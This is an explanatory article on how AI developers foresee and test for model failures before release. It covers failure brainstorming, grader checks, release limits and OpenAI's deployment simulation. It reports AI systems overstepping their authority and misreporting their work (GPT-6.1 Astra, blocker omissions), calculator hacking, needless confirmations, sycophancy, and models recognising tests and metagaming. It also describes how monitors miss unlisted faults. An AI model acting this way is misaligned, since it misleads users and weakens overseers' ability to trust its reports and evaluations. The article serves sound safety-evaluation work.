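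The estimate is usually too low, because some failures are more obvious than others. Suppose there are 100 failures, 40 obvious and 60 obscure, and each team finds 60% of the obvious ones and 10% of the obscure ones. Each list then has 24 + 6 = 30 entries. On average the lists will share about 15, nearly all of them obvious, and the formula gives 30 × 30 / 15 = 60. The teams have found 45 failures and think 15 are left, when there are 55.

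Similar training makes this problem worse. *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety* (Anjalee, Rutter and Samaranayake, 2021) reports on 13 pharmacists at a hospital in Sri Lanka who formed two teams to study how they dispensed medicines. They had all attended the same safety workshop, and one researcher led both teams' meetings. The teams listed 48 and 42 failure modes. According to the paper's text, 69 of these 90 were common to both teams, but its table shows 24 shared failures, ten that only one team found and eight that only the other found.

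Applied to the figures in the table, the formula gives a total of about 45 failures, of which the teams found 42. Anjalee and colleagues take the large overlap as a sign that FMEA is reliable, but it may equally mean that pharmacists think alike. The teams included no doctors, nurses or patients, so neither list would contain failures that pharmacists tend not to notice.

The estimate can also be too high, for example when two teams describe the same failure in different words and nobody notices. If two lists have little in common, there are probably many failures left to find, but two similar lists are only weak evidence that the search is nearly complete. A developer using the method for a chatbot would do better to compare lists from people with different jobs, such as engineers and those who answer users' complaints, than lists from two groups of engineers.

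### The cost in staff time

The lung radiotherapy analysis took 29.5 hours of staff time, nearly half of it the facilitator's. Other radiotherapy analyses that Gilmore and Rowbottom cite took between 30 and 258 hours, and the longest identified 409 failure modes. In Sri Lanka, 13 pharmacists each attended five two-hour meetings, for a total of 130 hours, not counting the facilitator's time.

In *Failure mode and effects analysis too little for too much?* (2012), Dean Franklin, Shebl and Barber describe a typical hospital FMEA as eight people attending eight meetings of an hour and a half, or 96 person-hours. In passages that Westgard quotes, they were surprised that such a widely used method appeared to have no evidence that its results were valid and reliable. They also thought its scores gave an unwarranted impression of precision.

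In *A group‐based hands‐on seminar for teaching failure mode and effects analysis*, groups with little time for discussion listed mainly the common failures of everyday practice. A second team or an experienced colleague would probably have named those failures anyway.

### Does a premortem make people 30% better at foreseeing problems?

Premortems are quicker than an FMEA, and people who recommend them often say they improve foresight by 30%. The figure comes from Klein's 2007 article on the method, which credits Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) with showing that people who imagine an event has already happened are 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes.

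The 1989 paper, *Back to the Future*, doesn't support the word "correctly", because the researchers didn't check whether participants' reasons were right. They counted and classified the reasons participants gave for various events. People gave more reasons when they took the event as certain, and whether it lay in the past or the future mattered much less. This gives some support to treating the failure as certain, as a premortem does, but a person who thinks of 13 reasons instead of ten may have added three bad ones.

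Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the method more directly in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence*. They asked 178 people to assess a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic, using a premortem or another approach, such as listing pros and cons. The premortem lowered confidence in the plan the most. Lower confidence is useful if the plan is bad, but the experiment couldn't show whether people had found the plan's real faults, because nobody put it into practice. Klein also invented the technique.

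The evidence is better for the first step of a premortem, in which people write down their reasons alone. Taylor, Berry and Block found in 1958 that people who worked separately and then pooled their ideas produced more than groups of the same size who talked together, and many later experiments had the same result. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, mention two reasons. People in groups have to wait while others speak, which researchers call production blocking, and they hold back ideas for fear of what others will think. Diehl and Stroebe showed in 1987 that waiting matters a great deal, since even people in separate rooms produced far fewer ideas when they had to take turns.

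These experiments also count ideas without checking predictions, but a longer list has more chances of containing a real failure. When people write their lists alone, the lists also stay independent of one another, which helps a team that wants to use the overlap estimate.

People still need to meet afterwards. When the seven radiotherapy staff scored 34 failures separately, their scores for half of the failures differed by more than five points on at least one ten-point scale. Often one person had pictured a mild, common version of the failure and another a severe, rare one. They might not have noticed this if they had only averaged their scores.

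### What have the studies of AI tools measured?

A language model can produce a long list of harms in seconds, and researchers have built several tools that use this ability. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) combines faulty AI behaviours with groups they might affect, turns each combination into a short scenario, and collects descriptions of the harm from crowd workers and a model. *Farsight* (2024) suggests uses, affected people and harms to someone building an AI application, and shows them reports of related incidents.

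In *ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, 2025), students and GPT-4 read scenarios about biased systems for hiring or diagnosis and chose the likely harms from a list. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) searches 2,034 past AI incidents for those most relevant to a new product.

| Tool | Who took part | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| AHA! | Crowd workers, a language model and nine professionals in responsible AI | Variety of 4,113 suggested harms; the professionals' opinions |
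| Farsight | 42 people who build AI prototypes | How well they could identify harms afterwards; how useful they found the tool |
| ECHO | 251 students and GPT-4 | Which harms seemed plausible to them |
| RiskLens | 21 people familiar with AI | Their ratings of their own risk plans; GPT-4o's view of which incidents were relevant |

None of these studies measured how many real failures a tool predicted. The Farsight study came closest to measuring a skill, because participants had to think of harms without help after using the tool, but the researchers could only judge whether those harms were plausible. Students in the ECHO study picked harms from a fixed list, so they had little chance of discovering an unexpected one. The list left out harms to society as a whole, which the researchers found too hard to trace to particular design decisions.

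The 21 people who used RiskLens rated their revised plans higher than their first ones on all 11 measures. But the study had no comparison group, and most people who have just spent an hour or more improving a plan will think it is better.

Tang and colleagues also tested the tool on newer products. They trained it on products and incidents from before November 2024, then had it recommend incidents for 150 products from the following 20 months. GPT-4o chose the tool's recommendation over that of a simple text search in 85% of cases. By this measure the tool keeps working as products change, but GPT-4o had also supplied the ratings that the researchers used to train the tool. The result also doesn't show that any of the 150 products went on to fail in the way the incident suggested. A stricter test would have a tool list harms for products already on the market at some date, then count how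 many of the later incidents it had listed. The RiskLens collection has 1,688 incidents from after October 2024, which should be enough for such a test.

The study by Govers and colleagues is the closest evidence on this topic, because one of its two subjects was a chatbot companion. In ten workshops, 54 people worked in teams to list benefits, risks and remedies, some with help from an AI tool. For the chatbot, teams with the tool produced 48% more ideas overall but only 20% more risks (96 versus 80), as much of the gain was in benefits and remedies. Experts rated the risks from AI-assisted teams as somewhat more plausible and severe, but no more unusual.

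The AI's suggestions were mostly about what the model could or couldn't do, while people thought more about long-term and society-wide effects. Emotional dependence is one of those effects, so a developer that left the brainstorming to a model might get a longer list with fewer of the harms that are easiest to miss. One participant also said that under time pressure the team became "less critical of what the tool said". The workshops give some support to having people write their own lists first and turn to the AI when they run out of ideas, which most participants preferred.

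### From radiotherapy to chatbots

A list of possible failures for a chatbot will probably miss more than the hospital lists did. The radiotherapy staff had done the same job for years, in about 20 steps that hardly changed from one patient to the next. A chatbot has no fixed process, and its behaviour can change with every update in ways its developers don't understand, as with the goblins. The hospital figures may be a fair guide when the analysis covers one change, such as a new reward signal, but they are probably too optimistic for a whole model.

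The largest comparison for AI gives a similar result, though it is a different kind of evidence. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,901 AI incidents involving companies that report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In 45% of cases, the company had mentioned that type of risk in its filings before the incident. The criteria for a match were loose, because the study used only 24 broad types of risk and almost half of the valid matches rely on a general sentence about the company's AI.

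Companies write these filings for investors, so they may leave out risks that staff knew about but didn't expect to cost money. Tesla, for example, warned investors about its driver-assistance features, while Alphabet, Meta and Snap said little about people relying too much on their chatbots. OpenAI and Anthropic are not in the sample. The share of incidents whose risk type companies never disclosed, before or after the incident, fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Companies may have become better at foreseeing harm, or they may just be listing more risks.

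Unlike hospitals, developers can try a suspected failure on a model hundreds of times without hurting anyone, and they have far more past conversations to consult than a hospital has incident reports. At the German hospital, 15 months of reports enlarged the list from 23 failure modes to 39. A 96-hour analysis is also practical, since it is less than three weeks' work for one person. A company that updates its model every month could keep the list and revise only the rows that a change affects.

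But user reports tend to miss omissions, just as the lists do. A patient may not know that a nurse has skipped a dose, and the soup-shop owner won't complain that the chatbot left out the passers-by if she hasn't noticed the problem herself. A developer that wants such failures on its list will have to ask about omissions deliberately.

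## How does a failure on a list become a test that can stop a release?

On its own, a list entry such as "validates a user's false belief" gives a tester nothing to count and a manager no reason to delay a launch. Someone has to describe the behaviour exactly, build a test for it, and decide how bad a result must be to stop the release.

### Describing the behaviour and writing the scenarios

A usable description might be that the user treats a false belief as settled, the model can identify it as false when asked neutrally, and the reply affirms the belief or helps the user act on it without saying it is false. For example, a man writes that his bank has phoned to say his account is compromised, and he asks for help wording a message to his wife about moving their savings to the "safe account" the caller gave him. This is a common fraud. If the model writes the message and doesn't mention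 fraud, it has failed, even if every sentence in the message is accurate. The description should also list what doesn't count, such as fiction, jokes and questions on which informed people disagree.

The tester might then collect 50 false beliefs, from a wrong tax deadline to a conviction that the neighbours are sending coded messages, and write 20 versions of each. The versions would vary in length, some would include a memory profile, and in some the user would sound anxious. The set also needs users whose beliefs are true, such as a man who says his bank has frozen his card and who confirmed this by calling the number on the back. Otherwise, a model that contradicted every user would get a perfect score.

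### Checking the grader against people

A second model usually grades the replies, and people check a sample. If one reply in 20 is bad, a purely random sample will contain mostly good ones. People will learn more by reading every reply the grader flagged and a random selection of those it passed.

Suppose the grader flags 50 of 1,000 replies as bad, and people confirm 38 of them. People also check 200 of the 950 replies that the grader passed and find 3 bad ones, which suggests about 14 in all 950. The true total is then about 52, so the grader's figure of 5% is nearly right, but only because its 12 false alarms roughly cancel out its 14 misses. If the next version fails mainly in the subtle ways that this grader misses, the score will hardly change.

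Human reviewers make mistakes too, so someone should examine the cases where they and the grader disagree. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a grader for factual errors that agreed with human reviewers 75% of the time. When staff examined the disagreements, they found that the grader tended to correctly identify more errors than the humans did. The card reports no such check for its sycophancy grader.

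### How many prompts are enough?

Suppose the current model validates false beliefs in 5% of replies and the new candidate does so in 8%. The tester has to judge whether a gap of that size could be chance. The usual method divides the gap by its standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary from one set of prompts to another:

$$z = \frac{p_2 - p_1}{\sqrt{\dfrac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \dfrac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}}$$

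Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates and $n$ is the number of prompts per model. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error is 1.1 percentage points and the gap is about 2.7 standard errors. With 200 prompts, the gap is about 1.2 standard errors. Researchers conventionally want a gap of at least about two standard errors before they rule out chance. At that threshold, a tester with 200 prompts would miss a real rise of this size about three times in four, and a tester with 1,000 would miss it about once in five.

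These figures assume a perfect grader. With the 18.5% error rate from the study of 38 students, the same rise would appear as 21.7% to 23.5%. With 1,000 prompts, that measured rise would be only one standard error from zero. The tester would need about 7,300 prompts to make up for the grader's errors, so improving the grader is often the better choice.

Near-copies of a prompt also make a test set seem more informative than it is. The 1,000 prompts above are 20 versions of each of 50 beliefs, and a model that fails on one version will often fail on the others. If the correlation between versions is 0.2, the set provides about as much information as 208 independent prompts. A tester with a fixed budget should therefore test more beliefs rather than more versions of each.

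It helps to give both models the same prompts. Suppose that, out of 1,000 independent prompts, both models fail on 35, the old model alone fails on 15 and the new model alone fails on 45. The failure rates are still 5% and 8%, but the tester can now ignore the prompts on which the models behaved alike. Among the remaining 60, the 45-to-15 split is 3.9 standard errors from an even split.

### Setting the limit before anyone sees the score

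The developer now needs a rule, such as holding the release if the candidate's failure rate is more than two standard errors above the current model's, or above 10% in any case. The 10% limit keeps small increases from adding up unchecked. Without it, six updates could each add one percentage point and take the rate from 5% to 11%, and the test would probably pass every one of them.

Any such limit is partly arbitrary, since no calculation shows that 10% is acceptable and 11% is not. OpenAI's biology threshold is arbitrary too, and the company still acts on it. The developer can also work out how many bad replies a limit would allow. If 100,000 users a week bring the chatbot a false belief like those in the test, each percentage point is 1,000 bad replies a week.

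If a team sets no limit in advance, it judges the score after seeing it, when it also wants to launch. In August 2025, GPT-5's faster model, gpt-5-main, did significantly worse than GPT-4o on two categories of forbidden content. OpenAI released it anyway, noting that another of its models, o4-mini, scored about the same on threatening hate speech and that reviewers had found the sexual content to be of low severity. Both points may be sound, but a team that wants to launch can usually find another model that scored as badly.

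The rule should also name who may grant an exception, preferably someone who isn't responsible for the launch date. Exceptions are sometimes right, for instance when an update closes a security hole. Whoever grants one should give written reasons and set a deadline for engineers to fix the fault.

### Tools that write the conversations

Writing hundreds of scenarios by hand takes weeks. Anthropic has released two free tools that do much of this work, Petri in October 2025 and Bloom that December. With Petri, a researcher writes a short instruction, such as "see whether the model goes along with a user who is losing touch with reality". An auditor model then plays the user and invents whatever files or tools the scenario needs, and it can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try another approach. A judge model scores the transcript on many kinds of behaviour at once, which makes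 Petri good for a first look. Anthropic's first trial used 111 instructions on 14 models.

Bloom instead tests one behaviour in many situations. It analyses the researcher's description of the behaviour to establish what it means and what would count as evidence, generates scenarios, runs them with the model under test, and scores each conversation for the behaviour from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or more. Anthropic's first set of results covered four behaviours, including "delusional sycophancy", which is close to the entry discussed here.

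Anthropic checked Bloom on ten models that researchers had deliberately given an odd habit, comparing each with an ordinary model. Bloom distinguished the two in nine cases, and in the tenth a manual review found that the ordinary model had the habit about as often. Staff also scored 40 transcripts by hand. The best judge model, Claude Opus 4.1, ranked the transcripts in a similar order to the staff, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect match.

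This is encouraging, but a release decision needs more. A habit deliberately built into a model is easier to detect than a rise in a behaviour's rate from 5% to 8%. A judge can also rank transcripts perfectly but score them all two points too high, which would push many past the threshold of 7. And if Bloom generates new scenarios for each release, part of any change in the score will come from the scenarios. To avoid this, a developer could generate the set once with Bloom, have people remove the poor scenarios, and reuse the rest for every release.

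### What GPT-5's sycophancy scores can show

To test GPT-5 for sycophancy, OpenAI sent each model a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and might draw a bad reply, then scored the replies. GPT-4o scored 0.145, gpt-5-main 0.052 and the slower reasoning model 0.040, where lower is better. OpenAI also measured sycophancy in a random sample of replies from early A/B tests. Compared with GPT-4o, gpt-5-main was sycophantic 69% less often with free users and 75% less often with paying ones.

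The A/B measurement is the more important advance, because the A/B test of HH had measured only what users liked. It also agrees fairly well with the offline result, a fall of 64%. But OpenAI doesn't say how many messages it used, what a score of 0.145 means for a user, or what score would have delayed the launch. The baseline was the latest GPT-4o rather than HH, so the card doesn't show whether the test would have caught HH, the update that prompted it. OpenAI could find out by running the test on HH, much as Anthropic ran Bloom on deliberately flawed models.

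OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in GPT-5's training, which introduces a circularity. This was a sensible way to reduce sycophancy, but it could also teach a model to avoid only the flattery that a grader notices, as Steven Adler had feared. The figures from real traffic make it less likely that GPT-5 had merely learned the fixed test messages. But if OpenAI used a similar grader for training and testing, GPT-5 could still have learned to flatter in ways the grader misses.

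A developer can guard against this by keeping some test material away from training. OpenAI did so in its jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra, where half the prompts came from an attacker model that had supplied no training data. For sycophancy, a developer could test the model on false beliefs that the training team never sees and use a different grader. A team that uses a test to choose among candidate models will underestimate the chosen model's failure rate, even if it never trains on the test. If ten candidates all have a true failure rate of 8%, the luckiest will score about 6.7% on 1,000 prompts. The last test before launch should therefore use fresh prompts.

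Fresh prompts don't help if the model can detect that it is being tested. In *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*, Apollo Research found that GPT-5 showed awareness of an alignment test in 14% of samples, and could not rule out that the model behaves better in tests than in use.

### When to brainstorm, and when to retire a test

OpenAI took about three months to go from promising a sycophancy test to publishing results. A team that first thinks of a failure in the week before launch will rarely have time for the whole procedure, so it should hold the main brainstorming session when somebody proposes a training change, such as a new reward signal. Engineers can then build the test while the model trains.

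A second, shorter session before launch should cover the combined update and include the people who did the spot checks. Any new fault they suspect can get a quick test. If 100 prompts on the suspected fault produce no bad replies, the true rate of bad replies on similar prompts is probably below 3%. A test this small would not detect a rise from 1% to 2%, but it would show whether the model has a blatant fault.

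The third occasion is after an incident, when the team adds the failure to its list and asks what else the same cause could produce. OpenAI did something like this for GPT-5.4 Thinking when it kept tests for two deceptive behaviours it had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking. These were calculator hacking, mentioned earlier, and asking the user for unnecessary confirmations.

A list that gains entries at three points in every release will soon be too long to use. Many entries can share a test, and most need only a quick test or tracking. The developer can reserve blocking tests for serious failures that it can measure reliably. It can also retire tests that every recent model passes, as OpenAI did with two older tests of hidden malicious instructions. But training can bring an old fault back, so it makes sense to keep 100 prompts from each retired test and run them on every candidate.

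More blocking tests also mean more false alarms. If each test has a 2.5% chance of failing a sound model, a developer with 30 independent tests will delay more than half of its sound releases. Repeating a failed test on new prompts before delaying a release cuts the chance of a false alarm to about 2% across all 30 tests. The repeat should be larger, perhaps 3,000 prompts, so that it almost always detects a real rise from 5% to 8%.

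Staff should also read the failed replies. When GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on a test of hateful content, below an earlier model's 0.943, OpenAI traced the lower score to requests to translate hateful text, and its policies allow such translation. Staff could discover that in an afternoon, so a false alarm need not delay a useful update by more than a day or two.

### One Astra model cancelled, the next released

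In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within the scope of its authority and the other whether it reported its actions properly.

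This is probably the clearest public example of behavioural tests stopping a release at OpenAI, which gave up a more capable product as a result. The faults occurred in an agent doing work rather than a chatbot giving advice, but an agent that falsely reports what it has done also misleads the user.

Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that they scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses these omissions in a section called "Blocker Deception", where "blocker" means the obstacle. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, which it says substantially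 reduce the omissions.

OpenAI had measured this failure, published it and partly mitigated it, but the failure did not block the launch. There may be good reasons for treating the two models differently. GPT-6.1 had also overstepped its authority, which is worse than leaving something out of a report, and its scores may have fallen further. But the safety overview, as relayed in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), mentions no limit for these tests. Outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met a rule, received an exception, or was released because people saw the result and judged it tolerable. Mowshowitz also expects such tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he reads similar scores for a newer model as a sign of losing ground.

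The mitigation also has a gap, because OpenAI sells the models through its API to companies that build them into their own products, and those products may not include the Codex instructions. A developer that wants to count an instruction as a fix should rerun the failed test with the instruction in place, in every product that will use the model, and apply the original limit.

OpenAI handled a biological risk in the same model more strictly. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that the outside testers received access on 26 October and told OpenAI four days later that an early variant, with its outer filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the company strengthened an inner layer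 of protection even though the outer one was working. It had about two and a half weeks to do this before launch, which suggests that a fault found late can be fixed without a long delay.

### What became of the promises of May 2025?

OpenAI has visibly kept some of its promises. HH had a three-sentence release note, but OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists separate safety documents for small updates, including one for GPT-6 Sol and Luna in October 2026. The company has also improved its offline tests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced tests for emotional reliance and for replies to users with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. Between the August and October versions of ChatGPT's default model, the share of acceptable replies rose from 50.7% to 97.6% for emotional reliance and from 27.3% to 92.6% for delusion, psychosis or mania.

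The addendum also shows that OpenAI released the August model before either test existed. In the original GPT-5 card, OpenAI had described these problems as hard to measure and apparently rare. The test scores may also overstate the improvement, because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. A new model that was no better overall but failed on different cases would also have scored higher.

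| Promise | Evidence since |
|---|---|
| Add sycophancy tests to the release process | Results for GPT-5 in August 2025; no separate test described for GPT-6 Astra |
| Let behavioural problems block a launch | GPT-6.1 Astra cancelled; GPT-6.2 released with a known fault in its reports to users |
| Approve behaviour explicitly before each launch | No such decision described for GPT-6 Astra |
| Improve offline and A/B tests | Sycophancy measured in A/B traffic; new tests for emotional reliance and mental health |
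| Announce small updates and their limitations | Separate safety documents for several small updates |

The promise about sycophancy tests is the hardest to judge. The first seven safety topics in OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), on GPT-5.2, include hallucinations, health and deception, but not sycophancy. OpenAI could show whether it still runs the test by adding one line to each system card with the model's sycophancy score, the previous model's score and the limit.

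Outsiders can't check whether managers now give spot checks more weight. OpenAI promised an alpha phase only "in some cases", so it could launch a model without one and still keep that promise. A bad behavioural result can apparently now stop a launch at OpenAI, and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 is better evidence of this than any of the documents. But no public case shows that flattery alone would be enough to stop one.

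## Can testing find failures that nobody listed?

The tests in the previous section all start with a fault that somebody has already thought of. In June 2026 OpenAI described another approach, which it calls deployment simulation. An unreleased model replies to messages that real users have sent, and the company searches the replies for anything wrong. Nobody has to think of the fault in advance, but a person or a model still has to recognise it.

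### How deployment simulation works

The fullest account is by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They work at OpenAI, and their method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
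3. Run an automated audit of the replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on the company's list.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the instructions for a grader model, and count the bad replies of each kind. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
5. After launch, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare.

If the soup-shop owner had sent her plan to the current model last month, the candidate model might receive the same message and write its own reply, which she would never see.

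The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which were released between August 2025 and March 2026. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and software removed identifying details first. The sample left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and temporary chats, where some people may take their most private problems.

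The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were forms of disallowed content, such as hate. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty or shirking, such as inventing search results.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

OpenAI's usual test for disallowed content uses difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues compared this test with simulation on nine kinds of content over three updates, which makes 27 cases. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these (92%), while the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%), which is close to chance. Over all 27 cases, simulation was correct in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

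Forecasts of misbehaviour rates from simulated deployment were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Rates often change little from one model to the next, so a developer can forecast them quite well by assuming no change. For GPT-5.4, simulation beat this assumption on only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour and was no better on average. It came closer in 8 of the 11 cases where the real rate had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. A developer most needs a warning in those cases, though it can't know beforehand which they are.

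The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, in bad replies per 100,000.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
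| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Simulation predicted the tripling of lying about tools almost exactly, but it underestimated calculator hacking by a factor of 21. It also predicted slight falls in emotional reliance and the reinforcement of delusions, but both rose. These are the two behaviours here that are closest to what went wrong with HH. On a service that sends 100 million replies a day, the error for emotional reliance would amount to about 21,500 bad replies a day.

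Most of the largest errors seem to have come from the way OpenAI replayed the conversations. When the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own deployment, the rates should have matched the real ones, but some were far off. They suspect the main cause was a difference between the replay software and the live product's software, which they say they have since corrected. They calculate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfect replay, but they have not yet published new forecasts to confirm this.

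The timing of the forecasts also weakens the result a little. The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. It replaced them in April, after the launch but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes, and later corrected two errors in the figures it was comparing them with. The final forecasts of rates beat those based on difficult prompts by a barely statistically significant margin (p = 0.047). With the original March forecasts, the difference was not significant (p = 0.13). The researchers report all of this, but the conversations are private, so nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the analysis.

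### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 had a habit of using its web browser to do arithmetic and behaving as though it had searched the web, so a user might believe that it had looked something up. Few people brainstorming failures would have thought of this. OpenAI classes it as reward hacking, and it was the most frequent misaligned behaviour that the company measured in these releases.

Williams and colleagues later simulated GPT-5.1's launch using conversations with GPT-5 and ran their automated audit on the replies. The audit would have revealed calculator hacking before release. The GPT-5 conversations didn't need to contain the behaviour, because GPT-5.1 produced it in response to ordinary requests.

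Calculator hacking is the only new fault the team knows of in the ChatGPT conversations it studied, so the audit has been tested on just one case, which it found. The researchers already knew about the fault, and it was common. They call the result "limited positive evidence". By the time of GPT-5.4, calculator hacking was on the list and had its own grader, but the forecast of its rate was still the worst in the study. A few clear examples are enough to show that a model has a fault, but estimating how often it occurs requires a faithful replay.

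An audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations after launch found no new kind of misbehaviour. The team concludes that no new kind occurred in more than about one reply in 35,000. But that figure assumes the audit would detect any fault that appears at least ten times in the sample, and it is uncertain whether this holds for unfamiliar faults.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a more direct test, using a monitor for coding agents. Staff removed one kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions and checked whether it still flagged examples of that kind. Of the examples it had previously rated 3 on a severity scale from 0 to 4, 95% still scored at least 2, but fewer than half still scored 3. OpenAI's reviewers mainly read transcripts that score 3 or 4, so they would miss more than half the cases of an unlisted fault. They would still see plenty of examples of a common fault, but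 could easily miss a serious one that appeared only twice in the sample.

### Would it have found HH's flattery?

Sycophancy is not among the 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the study's appendix. If a model said "incredibly powerful" to someone who felt like a prophet, the mental health grader might well flag the reply, because it checks for replies that reinforce delusional beliefs. But no grader on the list covers praise for a bad business idea, such as a soggy cereal cafe.

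The audit for new faults might have caught the flattery, but only if the auditing model regarded it as misaligned. All but one of the graders in the DarkBench study missed more than half of the sycophantic replies, even though they had been told to look for them. A simpler search would show another model the old and new models' replies to the same messages and ask how they differ, without asking whether either is bad. HH's praise would probably have stood out, as would the goblins, but someone would still have had to decide that the difference mattered.

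Before the launch, OpenAI also had real conversations with HH from its A/B test. Simulation would have supplied more conversations like these, but the company hadn't asked the right question about the ones it had.

### Models that recognise a test

Simulation has a clearer advantage against evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested and may behave better than usual. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests on current models.

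Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. They showed a separate copy of the model a whole conversation and asked whether the conversation was a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how people would grade or monitor it.

| Sign of awareness | Real conversations | Simulated deployment | Alignment tests |
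|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | Nearly 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 62% to 76% |

The model recognised tests mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py, which real users rarely write. When it mistook a real conversation for a test, the user was often trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. A developer could improve its handwritten tests too, by including spelling mistakes and leaving out details as real users do.

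The advantage may be shrinking, at least for coding agents. Before launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic from a mix of models. Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol (34 against 73). The reduction was about as large when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned that it might be a test. That is reassuring only if models that suspect a test mention it in their reasoning, but Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes there.

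Astra voiced such awareness in up to half of the samples in Apollo Research's separate tests. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

### What old conversations leave out

Each simulation adds a single reply from the new model to a conversation with the old one, so the method can't show how a user would have responded to the new model. This matters for dependence and delusion, which build up as the user and the chatbot encourage each other. Williams and colleagues found in early experiments that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their estimates, but they were counting faults in individual replies. A conversation can go badly wrong without any one reply looking terrible. The long simulated conversations in the Astra system card are better suited to finding such failures, although their users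 are invented.

The mix of conversations also changes over time. The rate of a given misbehaviour typically varied more from week to week while a single model was in use than from one model to the next. Some of this weekly variation came from changes to the system prompt, but people also ask for different things in exam season than in August. Recent conversations are therefore probably a better guide than a sample spread over several months.

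Testing can also miss rare faults. OpenAI says its experiments couldn't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less often than once in 200,000 messages. Some of the worst behaviours are that rare, so the company still relies on red teaming and targeted tests for them.

Some of the graders also depend on the model's written reasoning. To catch a model stating as fact something it knows is false, the grader looks in the reasoning for signs that the model knew. If models come to reason less openly, these graders will report fewer faults even if the models commit just as many, so a falling rate could mean that faults have become harder to detect.

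Agents that use tools are harder to replay than chatbots because they may read files, send messages or change a database, and a developer can't test an unreleased model's safety by running it on live systems. OpenAI has another model simulate the tools instead. At first, a judge comparing real and simulated work mistook the simulation for the real one 11.6% of the time. The figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, once the simulating model could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code from that date, past tool responses and read-only services. For Astra it was 42.6%.

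### Can outsiders do the same?

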